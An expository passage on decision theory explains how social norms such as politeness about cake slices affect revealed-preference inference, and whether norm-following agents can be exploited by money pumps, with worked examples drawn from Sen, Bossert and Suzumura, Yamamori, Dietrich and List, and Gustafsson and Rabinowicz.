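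Anyone who can add options can steer a positional chooser, though the additions that work depend on the rule. Copies of an option would make no difference to someone who simply wanted the most cake. But a guest who takes the smaller of two slices, weighing 50 and 200 grams, will take 200 grams if the host adds a second 200-gram slice. Adding copies of the 50-gram slice would have no effect. A median chooser is sensitive to copies at either end, if each copy counts as a separate position. It takes 2 from slices of size 1, 2 and 3, but takes a slice of size 1 if the host adds two more of that size.

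### Whose scale counts

An option's position also depends on how the observer ranks the options. Kalai and colleagues mention the economist Daniel McFadden's observation that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine in restaurants. These diners follow a positional rule if the wines are ranked by price, but an observer who ranked them by region or alcohol content would probably see no pattern.

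A rule of manners may rely on a scale that the people at the table do not agree on. Bossert and Suzumura imagine a basket with one apple and one orange. Under Baigent and Gaertner's rule, a diner who prefers apples would have to take the orange, but this is not polite if everyone else prefers oranges.

Binder and van Hees (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and Individual Choice*, restate the rule with two rankings. The first, R, determines which option the norm forbids, and the second, R′, represents what the agent wants, so that C(S) = G(S \ G*(S, R), R′). Baigent and Gaertner's rule is the special case in which the two rankings are the same.

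Suppose a guest cares only about icing, and the small slice has the most, followed by the large and then the medium. The others at the table care about weight.

| Menu | Norm based on icing | Norm based on weight |
|---|---|---|
| {s, m} | m | s |
| {s, l} | l | s |
| {m, l} | m | m |
| {s, m, l} | l | s |

If the guest applies the norm to icing, modesty means giving up the small slice and taking the large one from the full plate, which will look greedy to everyone else. If the guest applies it to weight, the others will have nothing to complain about. But the choices in the last column also satisfy alpha and gamma, because a single ranking, s above m above l, explains them all.

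This example fits Baigent's (2007) conclusion in *Choice, norms and revealed preference* that choices shaped by a norm may or may not be consistent with maximizing a preference. Baigent therefore recommends studying particular classes of norms rather than norms in general. An observer who looked for norms only where someone violated alpha would not detect the norm this guest follows.

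## One preference behind many menus

Xu's two-step model, in which a norm removes options and the agent takes the best of the rest, has more general versions. A guest who fits any of them has the same preferences at every table, and only the slices the norm allows them to take differ.

### Sen's permissible sets

Sen had already set out one of these versions in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. A permissibility function K gives, for each menu S, the set K(S) of options that the person's self-imposed constraints allow. The person then chooses

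C(S) = M(K(S), R)

where R is the person's preference relation and M(K(S), R) contains the maximal options in K(S), meaning those to which the person strictly prefers no other option in K(S). A maximal option need not be at least as good as all the others. For someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, both are maximal, though neither is at least as good as the other.

An observer could more simply drop the constraint and attribute a different preference to the person. This always works if the preference may vary with the menu (Sen's Theorem 6.1). For each menu, the observer constructs an "as if" preference that puts every permissible option above every impermissible one and otherwise follows R. The maximal options under this preference are exactly the ones the person chooses. For a guest who wants more cake but never takes the uniquely largest slice, the "as if" preference ranks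 s above m on the plate {s, m}, and ranks m above s above l on the full plate.

Theorem 6.2 states that some constraints produce choices that no single "as if" preference, the same for all menus, can reproduce. Someone who never eats nuts does choose as if they ranked nuts last, as long as there is always something else to eat. But no fixed preference can reproduce the guest's manners, because choosing the maximal options under a fixed preference always satisfies alpha, which the guest violates.

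The "as if" preference is a poor guide to what the guest wants, because it ranks the smaller slice higher when the plate holds s and m. It also changes with each menu, so nobody could use it to judge whether the guest gained or lost over a series of plates. Keeping R and K separate provides one standard for every plate.

### Norms as forbidden pairs

Bossert and Suzumura use the two-step idea to revise the theory of revealed preference. They represent a norm as a set N of pairs (S, w), where each pair means that the agent may not choose w from S. With three slices, the rule against taking the uniquely largest one on offer consists of four pairs: ({s, m}, m), ({s, l}, l), ({m, l}, l) and ({s, m, l}, l). The options in S that the norm does not forbid form the admissible set, A_N(S), which plays the same role as Sen's K(S).

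The norm must leave at least one admissible option on every menu, so the guest may take a lone slice. Two norms that each meet this requirement can fail to meet it when combined. For example, a guest who must leave both the largest and the smallest slice can take nothing from a plate of two. According to Tamate (2015), in *External Norms and Systematically Observed Norms*, an advantage of specifying particular norms is that one can then analyse how they interact.

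A choice function C is rationalizable under the norm N if there is one relation R such that, for every menu S that the observer considers,

x ∈ C(S) exactly when x ∈ A_N(S) and x R y for every y in A_N(S).

The agent thus chooses the options that are at least as good as everything else the norm permits. If the norm forbids nothing, this is the ordinary theory. The observer can apply it to any collection of menus, even just two dinner parties, but the result about alpha and gamma requires choices from every menu.

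Bossert and Suzumura say that a choice reveals x to be at least as good as y, written x R_C y, only if the agent chose x when y was also on the menu and the norm permitted it. They require the norm's permission because taking s when m is available doesn't reveal that s is at least as good as m, as is usually inferred, if the norm forbade m.

| Menu | The norm forbids | The norm permits | The guest takes | What the choice reveals |
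|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s, m} | m | s | s | nothing |
| {s, l} | l | s | s | nothing |
| {m, l} | l | m | m | nothing |
| {s, m, l} | l | s and m | m | m is at least as good as s |

"Bigger is better" explains all four choices, since the guest always takes the largest slice that the norm permits. Only the choice from the full plate is evidence that the guest wants more cake. The choices from pairs are not evidence of any taste, even though they look like a taste for small slices.

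Even the guest's choice from the full plate doesn't show whether they would like l. The norm forbids taking l whenever there is another slice, so a guest who wanted l would choose the same way as one who disliked very large slices. The host could find out by adding a slice the same size as l, which would make both permissible, or a larger one, which would make l permissible.

### When a norm is not enough

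Bossert and Suzumura use a condition called N-conditional direct-revelation coherence to test whether a given norm N explains an agent's choices. Suppose N permits x on a menu S, and the agent's choices reveal x to be at least as good as every option that N permits on S. Then x must be in C(S), the set of options the agent chooses from S. By Theorem 1, C is rationalizable under N exactly when it meets this condition.

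To prove this, first suppose some relation R rationalizes the choices. If the agent ever chose x when the norm permitted y, then x R y. So if the choices reveal a permissible option x to be at least as good as everything permissible on S, R also ranks it that way, and x is in C(S). Conversely, suppose the choices pass the test, and use R_C as the preference. By definition, any chosen option is at least as good under R_C as everything permissible on its menu, and the test ensures that the agent chooses every permissible option that meets this condition. The observer therefore doesn't have to search for a preference, because R_C rationalizes the choices if any relation does.

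With only three slices, a guest who obeys the norm and takes one slice from each plate cannot fail the test. Now suppose there is also an extra-large slice, xl, and the guest takes m from {s, m, l} and s from {s, m, xl}. The norm permits both s and m on each plate, so if a preference explains these choices, the guest must find s and m equally good and be willing to take either slice from either plate. If the guest is only willing to take the slice they took from each plate, no preference explains the choices, even allowing for the norm.

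Theorem 1 allows R to contain cycles. The professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A passes the test if the dean only offers two contracts at a time and no norm applies. Bossert and Suzumura therefore prove two more theorems with stronger requirements.

Theorem 2 requires R to be Suzumura-consistent, which means that any cycle must consist entirely of indifference. The test is the same as before, except that the observer adds some comparisons to R_C. If a chain of revealed comparisons leads from x to y, and the choices also reveal y to be at least as good as x, the observer counts x as at least as good as y. For the professor, a chain leads from B to C to A, and the professor has chosen A over B, so the observer counts B as at least as good as A. The professor fails the test because someone with this preference would accept both A and B when offered the two, and the professor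 accepts only A.

Theorem 3 requires R to be transitive. The observer now adds x R y whenever a chain leads from x to y, whatever the choices reveal in the other direction. Suppose no norm applies, and a diner is happy with either an apple or a date, takes an apple over a banana, and takes a banana over a cherry. The diner accepts only the date from a basket containing an apple, a cherry and a date. A consistent relation can explain these choices because the diner may be unable to compare the apple with the cherry. But a transitive relation ranks the apple at least as high as the cherry, by way of the banana, so the diner should also have accepted the apple.

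Someone who uses a norm to defend an agent against the charge that it is exploitable needs at least Theorem 2, because an agent that passes only the test in Theorem 1 may follow its norm perfectly and still have cyclic preferences among the options the norm permits.

### Norms invented after the fact

All three theorems start with a given norm. Bossert and Suzumura allow N to be any set of pairs that leaves something admissible on each menu, though they do not regard every such norm as desirable. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, points out that an observer who has seen an agent's choices can therefore propose a norm that forbids everything the agent did not choose. The admissible options on each menu are then exactly the chosen ones, so a preference that ranks all options equally explains the choices.

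This works for any choice function. The professor counts as rational, and so does an agent that chooses by tossing a coin once for each menu. Yamamori compares this to interpreting whatever people do as what they had to do, and concludes that the theory cannot distinguish rational from irrational choice unless something limits which norms count. The theorems remain true, since they are only about what follows from a given norm, but they do not help someone who knows only the choices.

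Yamamori also asked when an agent's choices determine the norm uniquely, which they almost never do. Suppose an agent takes exactly one option from every menu, and at least one menu has two or more options. A norm that forbids every option the agent rejected explains its choices. A norm that permits one of those rejected options on one menu explains them too, if the agent ranks that option below the one it took.

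For the guest's four menus, there are 189 norms that leave at least one slice on each plate. Of these, 24 explain the guest's choices when combined with a suitable ranking. If the observer knows the guest prefers larger slices, only two remain: the rule against taking the uniquely largest slice, and the rule that forbids every slice the guest didn't take. If the observer knows the guest prefers smaller slices, 16 remain. The choices alone therefore determine neither the guest's preference nor the norm, though knowing the preference can almost determine the norm.

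The same choices can also imply opposite preferences, depending on the norm being followed. Yamamori suggests that Sen's diner might not want an apple at all. This diner takes one of two apples to avoid embarrassing the host, but can leave the last apple by pretending to think of the other guests. The polite diner makes the same choices but would be pleased to be handed the last apple.

The same problem arises with constraints other than norms. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) study agents who choose according to their preferences but face psychological constraints that an observer may be unable to see. In their example, a manager has the opportunity and incentive to commit fraud but lacks a convincing rationale for it, and so does not commit it. An observer who overlooked the constraint would conclude that the manager preferred honesty.

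### Stating the norm in advance

The explanation becomes testable if the observer has to state the norm before seeing the choices. An explanation allows more or fewer of the 24 possible patterns of choice from s, m and l depending on how much of it the observer states in advance.

| What the observer states in advance | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The guest prefers larger slices, but some unknown norm may apply | 24 |
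| No norm applies, but the ranking is unknown | 6 |
| The guest takes the second largest on some unknown scale | 6 |
| The guest never takes the uniquely largest slice, but the ranking is unknown | 2 |
| The guest never takes the uniquely largest slice and prefers larger slices | 1 |

Specifying only the guest's preference rules out none of the 24 choice patterns, because a norm could forbid whatever the guest leaves. Specifying only the norm rules out 22 of them, so following a known norm is a stricter requirement than maximizing an unknown ranking. Xu's intermediate approach fixes the form of the norm but leaves the scale to be inferred, and with three slices it is exactly as restrictive as ordinary maximization. A developer who attributed a language model's odd choices to a rule would likewise have to say what the rule was before testing the model.

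Yamamori suggests another restriction, which is to consider only norms that fit some ethical ranking of the options. This would presumably exclude many norms invented to fit the data, but an observer would still have to justify the ethical ranking.

### Simpler than the data

An observer who did not state a norm in advance can still check whether the norm is simpler than the choices it explains. With ten slices of different sizes, a norm against taking anything the guest leaves forbids 4,097 pairs of plate and slice. Writing it down would require recording what the guest took from each of 1,013 plates, which would repeat the data. The rule against taking the uniquely largest slice forbids 1,013 pairs, one for each plate, but one short sentence specifies them all.

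However, the number of forbidden pairs is a poor measure of simplicity. With three slices, the rule of manners forbids four pairs. The guest's choices also fit a preference for smaller slices combined with a norm that forbids only one pair, ({s, m, l}, s). The second explanation is simpler by this count, but it is hard to think of a reason to forbid the small slice only when all three slices are on the plate.

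*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) proposes a different way to limit the available explanations. In its theory, an agent cares about certain properties of the options, which can include how an option relates to the rest of the menu, and ranks bundles of those properties. In the paper's example, Polite Pauline cares about the size of a fruit and whether it is the last of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because taking the banana would leave none for anyone else. If every fruit is the last of its kind, she takes the largest.

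In this theory, an observer can again explain any choice by using properties that are too specific, such as "being this apple in this basket". Dietrich and List therefore require the observer to specify the possible properties first, and to leave out those that could not plausibly matter to the agent, such as whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters. The observer may claim that the agent's concerns change from one menu to another only if they can point to a difference between the menus that explains the change.

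They argue that relying on such assumptions is normal in science. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the difference. Postulating an unseen norm to explain an odd choice is similar. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal because astronomers could look for it, and a proposed norm should also have testable consequences.

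Unlike a list of forbidden pairs, the theory also distinguishes following a norm from failing to follow one. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline unless there is a chocolate-covered fruit in the basket, in which case the smell makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit. Bossert and Suzumura's theory can represent this as a norm that does not apply when there is chocolate. Dietrich and List represent it as a change in which properties William cares about. They associate such changes with bounded rationality but do not think all of them are irrational.

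### Testing a norm on new menus

Unlike a list of forbidden pairs, a norm stated in terms of properties can be used to predict choices from menus that are not on the list. Someone who has only seen Pauline choose among apples and bananas can predict that she will take a small plum from a basket with two small plums and one big peach, because the options have the same relevant properties as in her earlier choices. Dietrich and List prove that such predictions are correct if properties from the specified set explain all of the agent's choices, including the ones nobody has observed.

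Choices from new menus can also distinguish between explanations that fit the choices from old menus equally well. The three explanations below all fit the guest's choices from s, m and l.

| Norm | Preference | From {s, m, l} | From {s, m, l, xl} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the largest slice | larger slices | m | l |
| Never take the smallest of three or more slices | smaller slices | m | m |
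| Take only one of the two largest slices | smaller slices | m | l |

If a fourth slice is added and the guest takes l, the explanation in the middle row is refuted. But the other two explanations predict the same choice from any plate of slices of different sizes. A guest who wants as much cake as manners allow takes the second largest slice, and so does a guest who wants as little as the norm allows, because the smaller of the two largest slices is always the second largest.

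Theories of limited attention face a similar difficulty. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in *Revealed Attention*, point out that choosing y when x is available does not show that a shopper prefers y, since the shopper may not have noticed x. If shoppers could notice any set of products on any occasion, the theory would explain every possible choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing a product a shopper has not noticed does not change what the shopper notices. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) points out that even with this restriction, the theory can explain any choices among three items, so testing it requires at least four.

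This theory gives the wrong answer about what the guest wants. The guest takes m from the full plate but switches to s when l is removed. Under the theory, removing an unnoticed option makes no difference, so the guest must have noticed l and preferred m to it. But a guest with manners would rather have l. The restriction on attention does not suit norms, because removing an option that a norm forbids can change what else it forbids. Once l is gone, m is the largest slice, and the guest may no longer take it. A restriction can therefore make a theory testable and still lead an observer to infer the wrong preference.

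When choices from ordinary menus cannot show which preference lies behind them, Dietrich and List recommend other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons or how they respond to particular properties of the options. Removing the reason for the norm may also help. When nobody else wants cake, a guest whose only concern is to leave enough for others should take the largest slice, whereas a guest who wants as little cake as possible should take the smallest slice as soon as no norm prevents it.

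## Running a money pump against a norm-follower

Suppose we know that the guest prefers larger slices but follows a norm against taking the uniquely largest one. We no longer have to infer their standards from their choices, so we can check whether a trader who knows those standards could cause them a sure loss.

The three cases below are made up. The guest values the small slice at $1, the medium slice at $3 and the large slice at $6, and the trader charges a small fee e, say 10 cents, for some trades. The guest always obeys the norm, which concerns the size of the slices, not their price. Keeping a slice counts as choosing it, so when the trader offers the small slice s to a guest who holds the medium slice m, the guest is choosing from {s, m}.

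### Case 1: swaps between two slices

In the first case, the trader offers only swaps between two slices, and the guest treats each offer as a menu of two. The guest starts with l.

| The guest holds | The trader offers | The norm forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | m for e | l | The guest pays e and holds m |
| m | s for e | m | The guest pays e and holds s |
| s | m or l for free | the slice on offer | The guest keeps s |

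The guest's choices from pairs form no cycle, so no series of swaps can bring the guest back to a slice they have given up. Every swap they accept leaves them with a smaller slice, so with ten slices they could accept at most nine swaps.

The trader still profits, getting a large slice and 20 cents for a small slice. The guest would have more cake and more money if they had refused both offers, but keeping l would have violated the norm once the trader offered something smaller. The guest paid to obey the norm, which may be expensive, but did not pay for something they could have had for free.

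Other kinds of menu dependence can produce cycles even in choices from pairs. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies agents who care about both what they get and what the option they turned down would have given them. It shows that their choices from pairs can be intransitive, even if they use the same utility function for every pair and the results of the options are independent.

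For example, suppose each number below appears on two faces of a die, and a player only wants to roll higher than the die they turned down.

| Die | Numbers | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5/9 against B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5/9 against C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5/9 against A |

This player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like the professor with the three contracts, so the dean's method would work on this player too. The guest in Case 1 is therefore safe because of the particular norm they follow, since menu dependence in general doesn't guarantee safety.

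### Case 2: a plate that changes between offers

In the second case, the trader also controls what else is on the plate. The guest starts with s and considers each offer on its own.

| Offer | Plate | The norm forbids | The guest chooses | The guest now has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s, m, l}, with a fee of e for m or l | l | m | m − e |
| 2 | {s, m}, with a fee of e for s | m | s | s − 2e |

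At the first offer, the norm permits s and m, and m is worth $2 more to the guest, so paying 10 cents for it is a good deal. At the second offer, m is the uniquely largest slice, so the guest has to pay another 10 cents to go back to s. They end up with the slice they started with and 20 cents less, whereas refusing both offers would have cost nothing. The trader can then put l back on the plate and start again without ever giving it up, and ten rounds would cost the guest $2.

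The fee could be much higher. The guest would pay up to $2 at the first offer, because m is worth $2 more to them than s. At the second offer they would pay any fee, because the norm permits only s. A more flexible guest, like the mango lover who sometimes takes the last mango, would lose less. If violating the norm were as bad for this guest as losing $2.50, they would pay up to 50 cents to return to s, and would keep m if the fee were any higher.

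The pump also works only if keeping a slice counts as choosing it. If the norm covers only taking a new slice, the guest can keep m at the second offer. They have then paid 10 cents for a larger slice, which is an ordinary purchase.

### Foresight

The guest in Case 2 makes each choice as if it were their last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. But an exploitable agent has to know the whole series of offers in advance, and it has little reason to ignore this knowledge. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick's objection that someone who sees what is coming "may well reject the offer and thus stop the pump".

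The usual way to model foresight is backward induction. The agent works out what it would choose at the last offer, treats that choice as given when considering the offer before it, and continues back to the first offer.

For example, suppose the dean charges the professor only for the last of the three trades, from B back to A. The professor would pay, since A minus the fee is still better than B. Accepting B at the second trade would therefore lead to A minus the fee, and the professor prefers to keep C. Accepting C at the first trade then means ending up with C, which the professor prefers to A. The professor therefore trades once and stops, without paying anything.

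Backward induction also protects the guest in Case 2. They know that if they buy m, they will have to pay to return to s, so buying m means ending up with s − 2e. The norm forbids l, and s is better than s − 2e, so they refuse the first offer.

A guest who makes a plan could still lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes myopic choice from naive choice, in which an agent picks the best available plan without considering whether it will later abandon it. In Case 2, a naive guest would plan to buy m and keep it, since this is the best plan that avoids l. When the trader removed l, the guest would drop the plan and pay to return to s, losing the same 20 cents as the myopic guest.

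### The Upfront Money Pump

Foresight stops the standard pump, but Rabinowicz found another that works on people with cyclic preferences who use backward induction. In this pump, if the professor refuses a trade, the dean offers it again, making at most three offers in total. If the professor refuses the first offer, they will accept the next two and end up with B. If they accept it, they will also accept the other two trades and end up with A minus the fee. Since the professor prefers A minus the fee to B, they accept all three trades.

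This argument assumes that the professor would choose rationally, and expect to keep doing so, even after making a choice that backward induction rules out. But someone who has just chosen irrationally might reasonably doubt that they will choose well next time.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with their Upfront Money Pump. The professor again starts with A, and the dean announces three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series.

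| Offer | What the dean offers | If the professor refuses | The professor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A for a fee | They will take B at offer 2 | Pay the fee |
| 2 | Trade A for B for free | They will take C at offer 3 | Take B |
| 3 | Trade A for C for free | They keep A | Take C |

The professor would take C at offer 3, because they prefer C to A. So at offer 2 they are effectively choosing between B and C, and they would take B. At offer 1 they are then choosing between A minus the fee and B, and they pay the fee. But if they had refused all three offers, they would have kept A for free.

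Under backward induction, the professor should accept every offer here, and accepting ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore replace the disputed assumption with the weaker one that the professor stays rational, and trusts themselves to do so, as long as they have not yet chosen irrationally. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. The professor would then still be rational at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, they would take C at offer 3, but they prefer B to C, so refusing offer 2 would be irrational. They would therefore take B. But they prefer paying for A to getting B, so refusing offer 1 is irrational too.

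The same method can extract a large sum if the professor will always pay one more cent to move to the preferred contract. The dean makes a long series of offers that go around the cycle, and each offer costs one cent more than the one after it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version in which the agent immediately pays just over $1,000,000 for something they could have kept for free.

Other philosophers have tried to answer the foresight objection without backward induction. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty modifies the standard pump so that dominance reasoning leads an agent with intransitive preferences to accept the trades. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find this approach fully satisfactory.

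All of these pumps target agents whose preferences between pairs of options are intransitive. The guest's pairwise preferences are transitive, so a pump that works on a guest with foresight must use changes in the menu.

### Case 3: a pump that foresight does not stop

In the third case, the trader tells the guest in advance about two plates. The guest has no slice yet and may take only one in total.

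| Plate | Options |
|---|---|
| First | Take m for e, take l for free, or wait for the second plate |
| Second | Take s for free or take m for free |

At the second plate, m is the uniquely largest slice, so the guest would take s. At the first plate, the guest is therefore effectively choosing between m − e, l and s. The norm forbids l, and the guest prefers m − e, worth $2.90, to s, worth $1. So they pay 10 cents for m, although they could have waited and taken it from the second plate for free.

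The large slice has to be on the first plate but not on the second. If it were on neither, m would be the uniquely largest slice the guest could get, so they would wait and take s for free. If it were on both, they would wait and take m for free. The trader can safely offer l for free, because the guest will never take it.

This pump meets the conditions for exploitation that the story of the dean did not. The guest knows about both plates from the start, the trader knows nothing the guest doesn't, and the loss is certain. The trader could also run the pump on a guest who already holds m. The trader would first let the guest choose between paying a fee to keep m for good and swapping it for l, and would then offer to swap m for s. If this guest refused everything, they would keep m for free, just as the professor would keep A.

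The case also has the feature that makes the Upfront Money Pump convincing. If waiting were rational, the guest would still be rational at the second plate and would take s. Waiting would therefore mean giving up m − e for s, which the guest does not want to do while l is on the plate. So waiting cannot be rational.

One might object that m was never really available for free, because the guest cannot make their later self take it. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers this objection for agents with cyclic preferences. It answers that the structure of the agent's preferences prevents them from getting the free option, and that the money pump is meant to criticise this structure rather than the first choice. Similarly, the guest's first choice is sensible given their standards, and the norm prevents them from getting the free slice.

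This does not prove that the guest should give up the norm. Rabinowicz accepts that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited despite foresight, but denies that this alone shows their preferences are irrational. The same could be said of the guest, who may have good reasons for the norm and consider 10 cents a small price. Whether the fee buys the guest something real is also open to dispute.

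### Counting slices still to come

So far, the norm has applied to the slices the guest can get at each plate. But with several plates, it isn't obvious which slices the norm should take into account. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) raises this question for any menu-dependent rule combined with backward induction. The agent could compare its options with every plan, or only with the plans it would carry out.

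The answer can affect how much the guest loses. Suppose the trader adds two plates before those in Case 3. The guest may again take only one slice.

| Plate | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take m for 3e, take l for free, or wait |
| 2 | Take s for 2e, or wait |
| 3 | Take m for e, take l for free, or wait |
| 4 | Take s for free or take m for free |

The first kind of guest counts only the slices on the current plate and the slice they would actually end up with by waiting. At plate 3 they would pay e for m, as before. At plate 2, waiting would get them m, which is larger than the s on offer, so they follow the norm and take s for 2e. At plate 1, waiting would get them s − 2e, so they prefer to pay 3e for m. They lose 30 cents instead of 10, and the trader could make them lose any amount by adding more plates.

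A guest who counts every slice they could still reach loses less. At plate 2, they count l, which will be available at plate 3 and makes m permissible. So they wait at plates 1 and 2 and pay only 10 cents for m at plate 3.

Looking ahead can also eliminate a loss entirely. Suppose a guest holds m, and the trader shows them {s, m} and then {s, m, l}, charging e for any swap. If the norm applies to each plate separately, even a guest with foresight has to swap m for s, because the norm permits only s at the first plate. The guest then buys m back at the second, losing 20 cents in total. But a guest who counts the large slice still to come can keep m throughout.

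In Case 3, however, no large slice is still to come when the guest reaches the second plate. m would be permissible there only if the guest counted a slice they had already passed.

### Counting slices already passed by

Suppose the guest does count it. At the second plate, the norm applies to {s, m, l}, even though only s and m are left, so the guest may take m. Knowing this, they wait at the first plate and get m for free, which avoids the loss.

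This guest violates a principle that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational to choose depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. If two guests each face a plate with s and m, the same options must be rational for both, even if only one of them has passed by l. But the guest who counts past options takes m after passing by l and s otherwise.

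Backward induction relies on separability when we work out the last choice without considering how the agent got there. The Upfront Money Pump also relies on separability, because it assumes that the professor will prefer C to A at the last offer whatever they have already refused.

The results for the different kinds of guest are as follows.

| How the guest decides | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
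| Myopic choice | s − 2e | m − e |
| Naive choice | s − 2e | s |
| Backward induction | s | m − e |
| Backward induction, counting slices passed by | m − e | m |

In Case 3, the myopic guest treats waiting as leaving without cake, so they pay for m. The naive guest waits because they plan to take m for free, but then takes s when the second plate arrives. In Case 2, the guest who counts past slices pays 10 cents for m and can then keep it.

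The same question comes up for people who try to minimize regret. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a student who has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be hard. The student measures a plan's regret as the gap between its result and the best result any plan on the menu would have given, and wants the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The numbers in the table are made up but fit the paper's assumptions.

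| Plan | Value if easy | Value if hard | Largest regret, all three plans | Largest regret, last two plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | not available |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the best plan is to play and then study. By the second day, the student can no longer study on both days. If they drop the option of studying on both days from the comparison, playing has the smaller regret, so they put off studying again. If they keep it, the regrets are still 3 and 4, and they study as planned.

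Halpern and Leung prove that a student who keeps all the original plans in the comparison, and learns nothing new about the world, will never reverse their preferences in this way. Their proof uses alpha. Once the menu used for comparison is fixed, removing plans the student can no longer carry out does not change which of the others is best. Similarly, if the guest always applies the norm to {s, m, l}, they rank m first, s second and l last at every plate, even after the trader removes a slice.

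New information can still cause reversals. In another example, the student plans to study on the second day, then learns after the first day whether the exam is hard. Whether or not it is hard, the student now prefers to play, even though they still take into account the plans they have passed up.

### What it costs to remember

Giving up separability makes planning harder. Normally an agent can solve each part of a decision tree separately and then combine the results, which is called dynamic programming. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that this fails if the best choice in one part of the tree depends on other parts. He proposes practical, computable ways for an agent's successive selves to cooperate and avoid money pumps.

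The guest's task is easier because they only have to remember the size of the largest slice they have passed up. If that slice was at least as large as every slice on the current plate, the norm forbids nothing. Otherwise, the norm applies to the current plate as usual. A norm that depended on every option the guest had ever refused would require much more memory.

Deciding when the guest should forget earlier slices is harder. A guest who remembered every slice they had ever passed by would eventually have seen an enormous one. They could then take the largest slice at every ordinary dinner without breaking the norm. But a guest who forgets too soon is back in Case 3. A sensible guest might count every slice offered during one dinner, but then the trader has a reason to argue that the second plate belongs to a different dinner.

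What happened to the large slice may also matter. If someone else ate it, a guest who takes m has left the best slice for another person, which fits the purpose of the norm. If the trader threw it away, m is the best slice left, and taking it from a plate of two may look as greedy as if the large slice had never been there. So whether the guest should count past options depends on the reason for the norm.

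### Safety without consistency

A guest who always counts every slice offered over the whole dinner cannot be made to pay for something they could have had for free at that dinner. Their ranking stays fixed all evening and places any slice above the same slice with a fee, and backward induction leads them to the best result they can reach. But their choices across different dinners still violate alpha, gamma and the weak axiom.

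Cubitt and Sugden (2001) proved a much more general result of this kind in *On money pumps*. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they call maximal opportunism. Invulnerability alone is a weak requirement, since someone could meet it by refusing every trade, including the good ones. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

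They also identified two conditions that restore consistency. Together with maximal opportunism, these conditions imply that there is a choice function that fits a single ordering of the options and satisfies the sure-thing principle. This principle says that a choice between two gambles should not depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. Anyone using money pumps to defend the standard theory therefore has to defend more than the advice to avoid being pumped and take good opportunities.

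Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, suggests a different limit on such arguments. Anyone competent at logic and mathematics can be exploited only if they decide issues one at a time instead of all together. In Case 3, a guest who could settle both plates with one decision would choose from m − e, l, s and m, and would take m for free. But deciding everything together can be burdensome and inconvenient, especially when the choices are spread over time. Rabinowicz therefore reads the arguments as advising people to have consistent preferences if they want to be able to decide things separately.

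How much the guest loses also depends on who else is trading. In Case 3, a second trader could win the guest's business by offering m on the first plate for 5 cents, and the first trader might then offer it for 4. *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) presents a model of an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences may be unstable or incoherent. One interpretation of its result is that competition makes the overall effect of money pumps benign. The guest has no such protection if only one trader controls what goes on the plate.

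## Whether the norm belongs in the description of the outcome

The guest in Case 3 pays 10 cents for a medium slice, m, that would have been free at the next plate. Whether this is a loss depends on whether taking m from either plate counts as the same outcome. The first plate also holds a larger slice, whereas m would be the largest slice left on the second. A defender of the guest can say that these are different outcomes, that the fee bought the better one, and that the guest was never inconsistent.

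On this defence, the medium slice taken as the second largest (m₂) is a different outcome from the same slice taken as the largest (m₁). The small, medium and large slices are still worth $1, $3 and $6. Suppose breaking the norm is as bad for the guest as losing $6.

| Outcome | Value to the guest |
|---|---|
| m₂ | $3.00 |
| m₂ for a fee of 10 cents | $2.90 |
| s | $1.00 |
| l, taken as the largest | $0.00 |
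| m₁ | −$3.00 |

This ranking never changes. It makes the slice the guest could have had for free the worst outcome in the table, and it explains why they pay for m at the first plate and would take s at the second.

*Money-Pump Arguments* counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for a "souring" of what it could have kept, which is an option that differs only in being worse in some respect the agent cares about. Compared with m₁, m₂ for 10 cents is worse in money but better in manners. It is not a souring of m₁, because the guest gets something of value for the 10 cents.

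The defence is less successful for the myopic guest in Case 2, who buys m, pays to return to s once the trader has removed l, and ends up 20 cents poorer. The small slice is not the largest on either plate, so this guest has the same outcome as at the start, minus the money. They bought m₂, and the trader turned it into m₁ by taking l away. The guest could avoid the loss by anticipating this, without changing their preferences.

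Some polite people have preferences that form a cycle even when they choose between two options at a time. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a case of Sen's in which the host keeps whichever dessert the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. This cycle has the same form as the professor's, so the Upfront Money Pump works on this guest. Holding the big apple, they will pay to keep it rather than face an offer of the orange and then one of the small apple. They could keep it without paying by refusing every offer, but turning down the small apple would be rude, and paying the fee avoids that.

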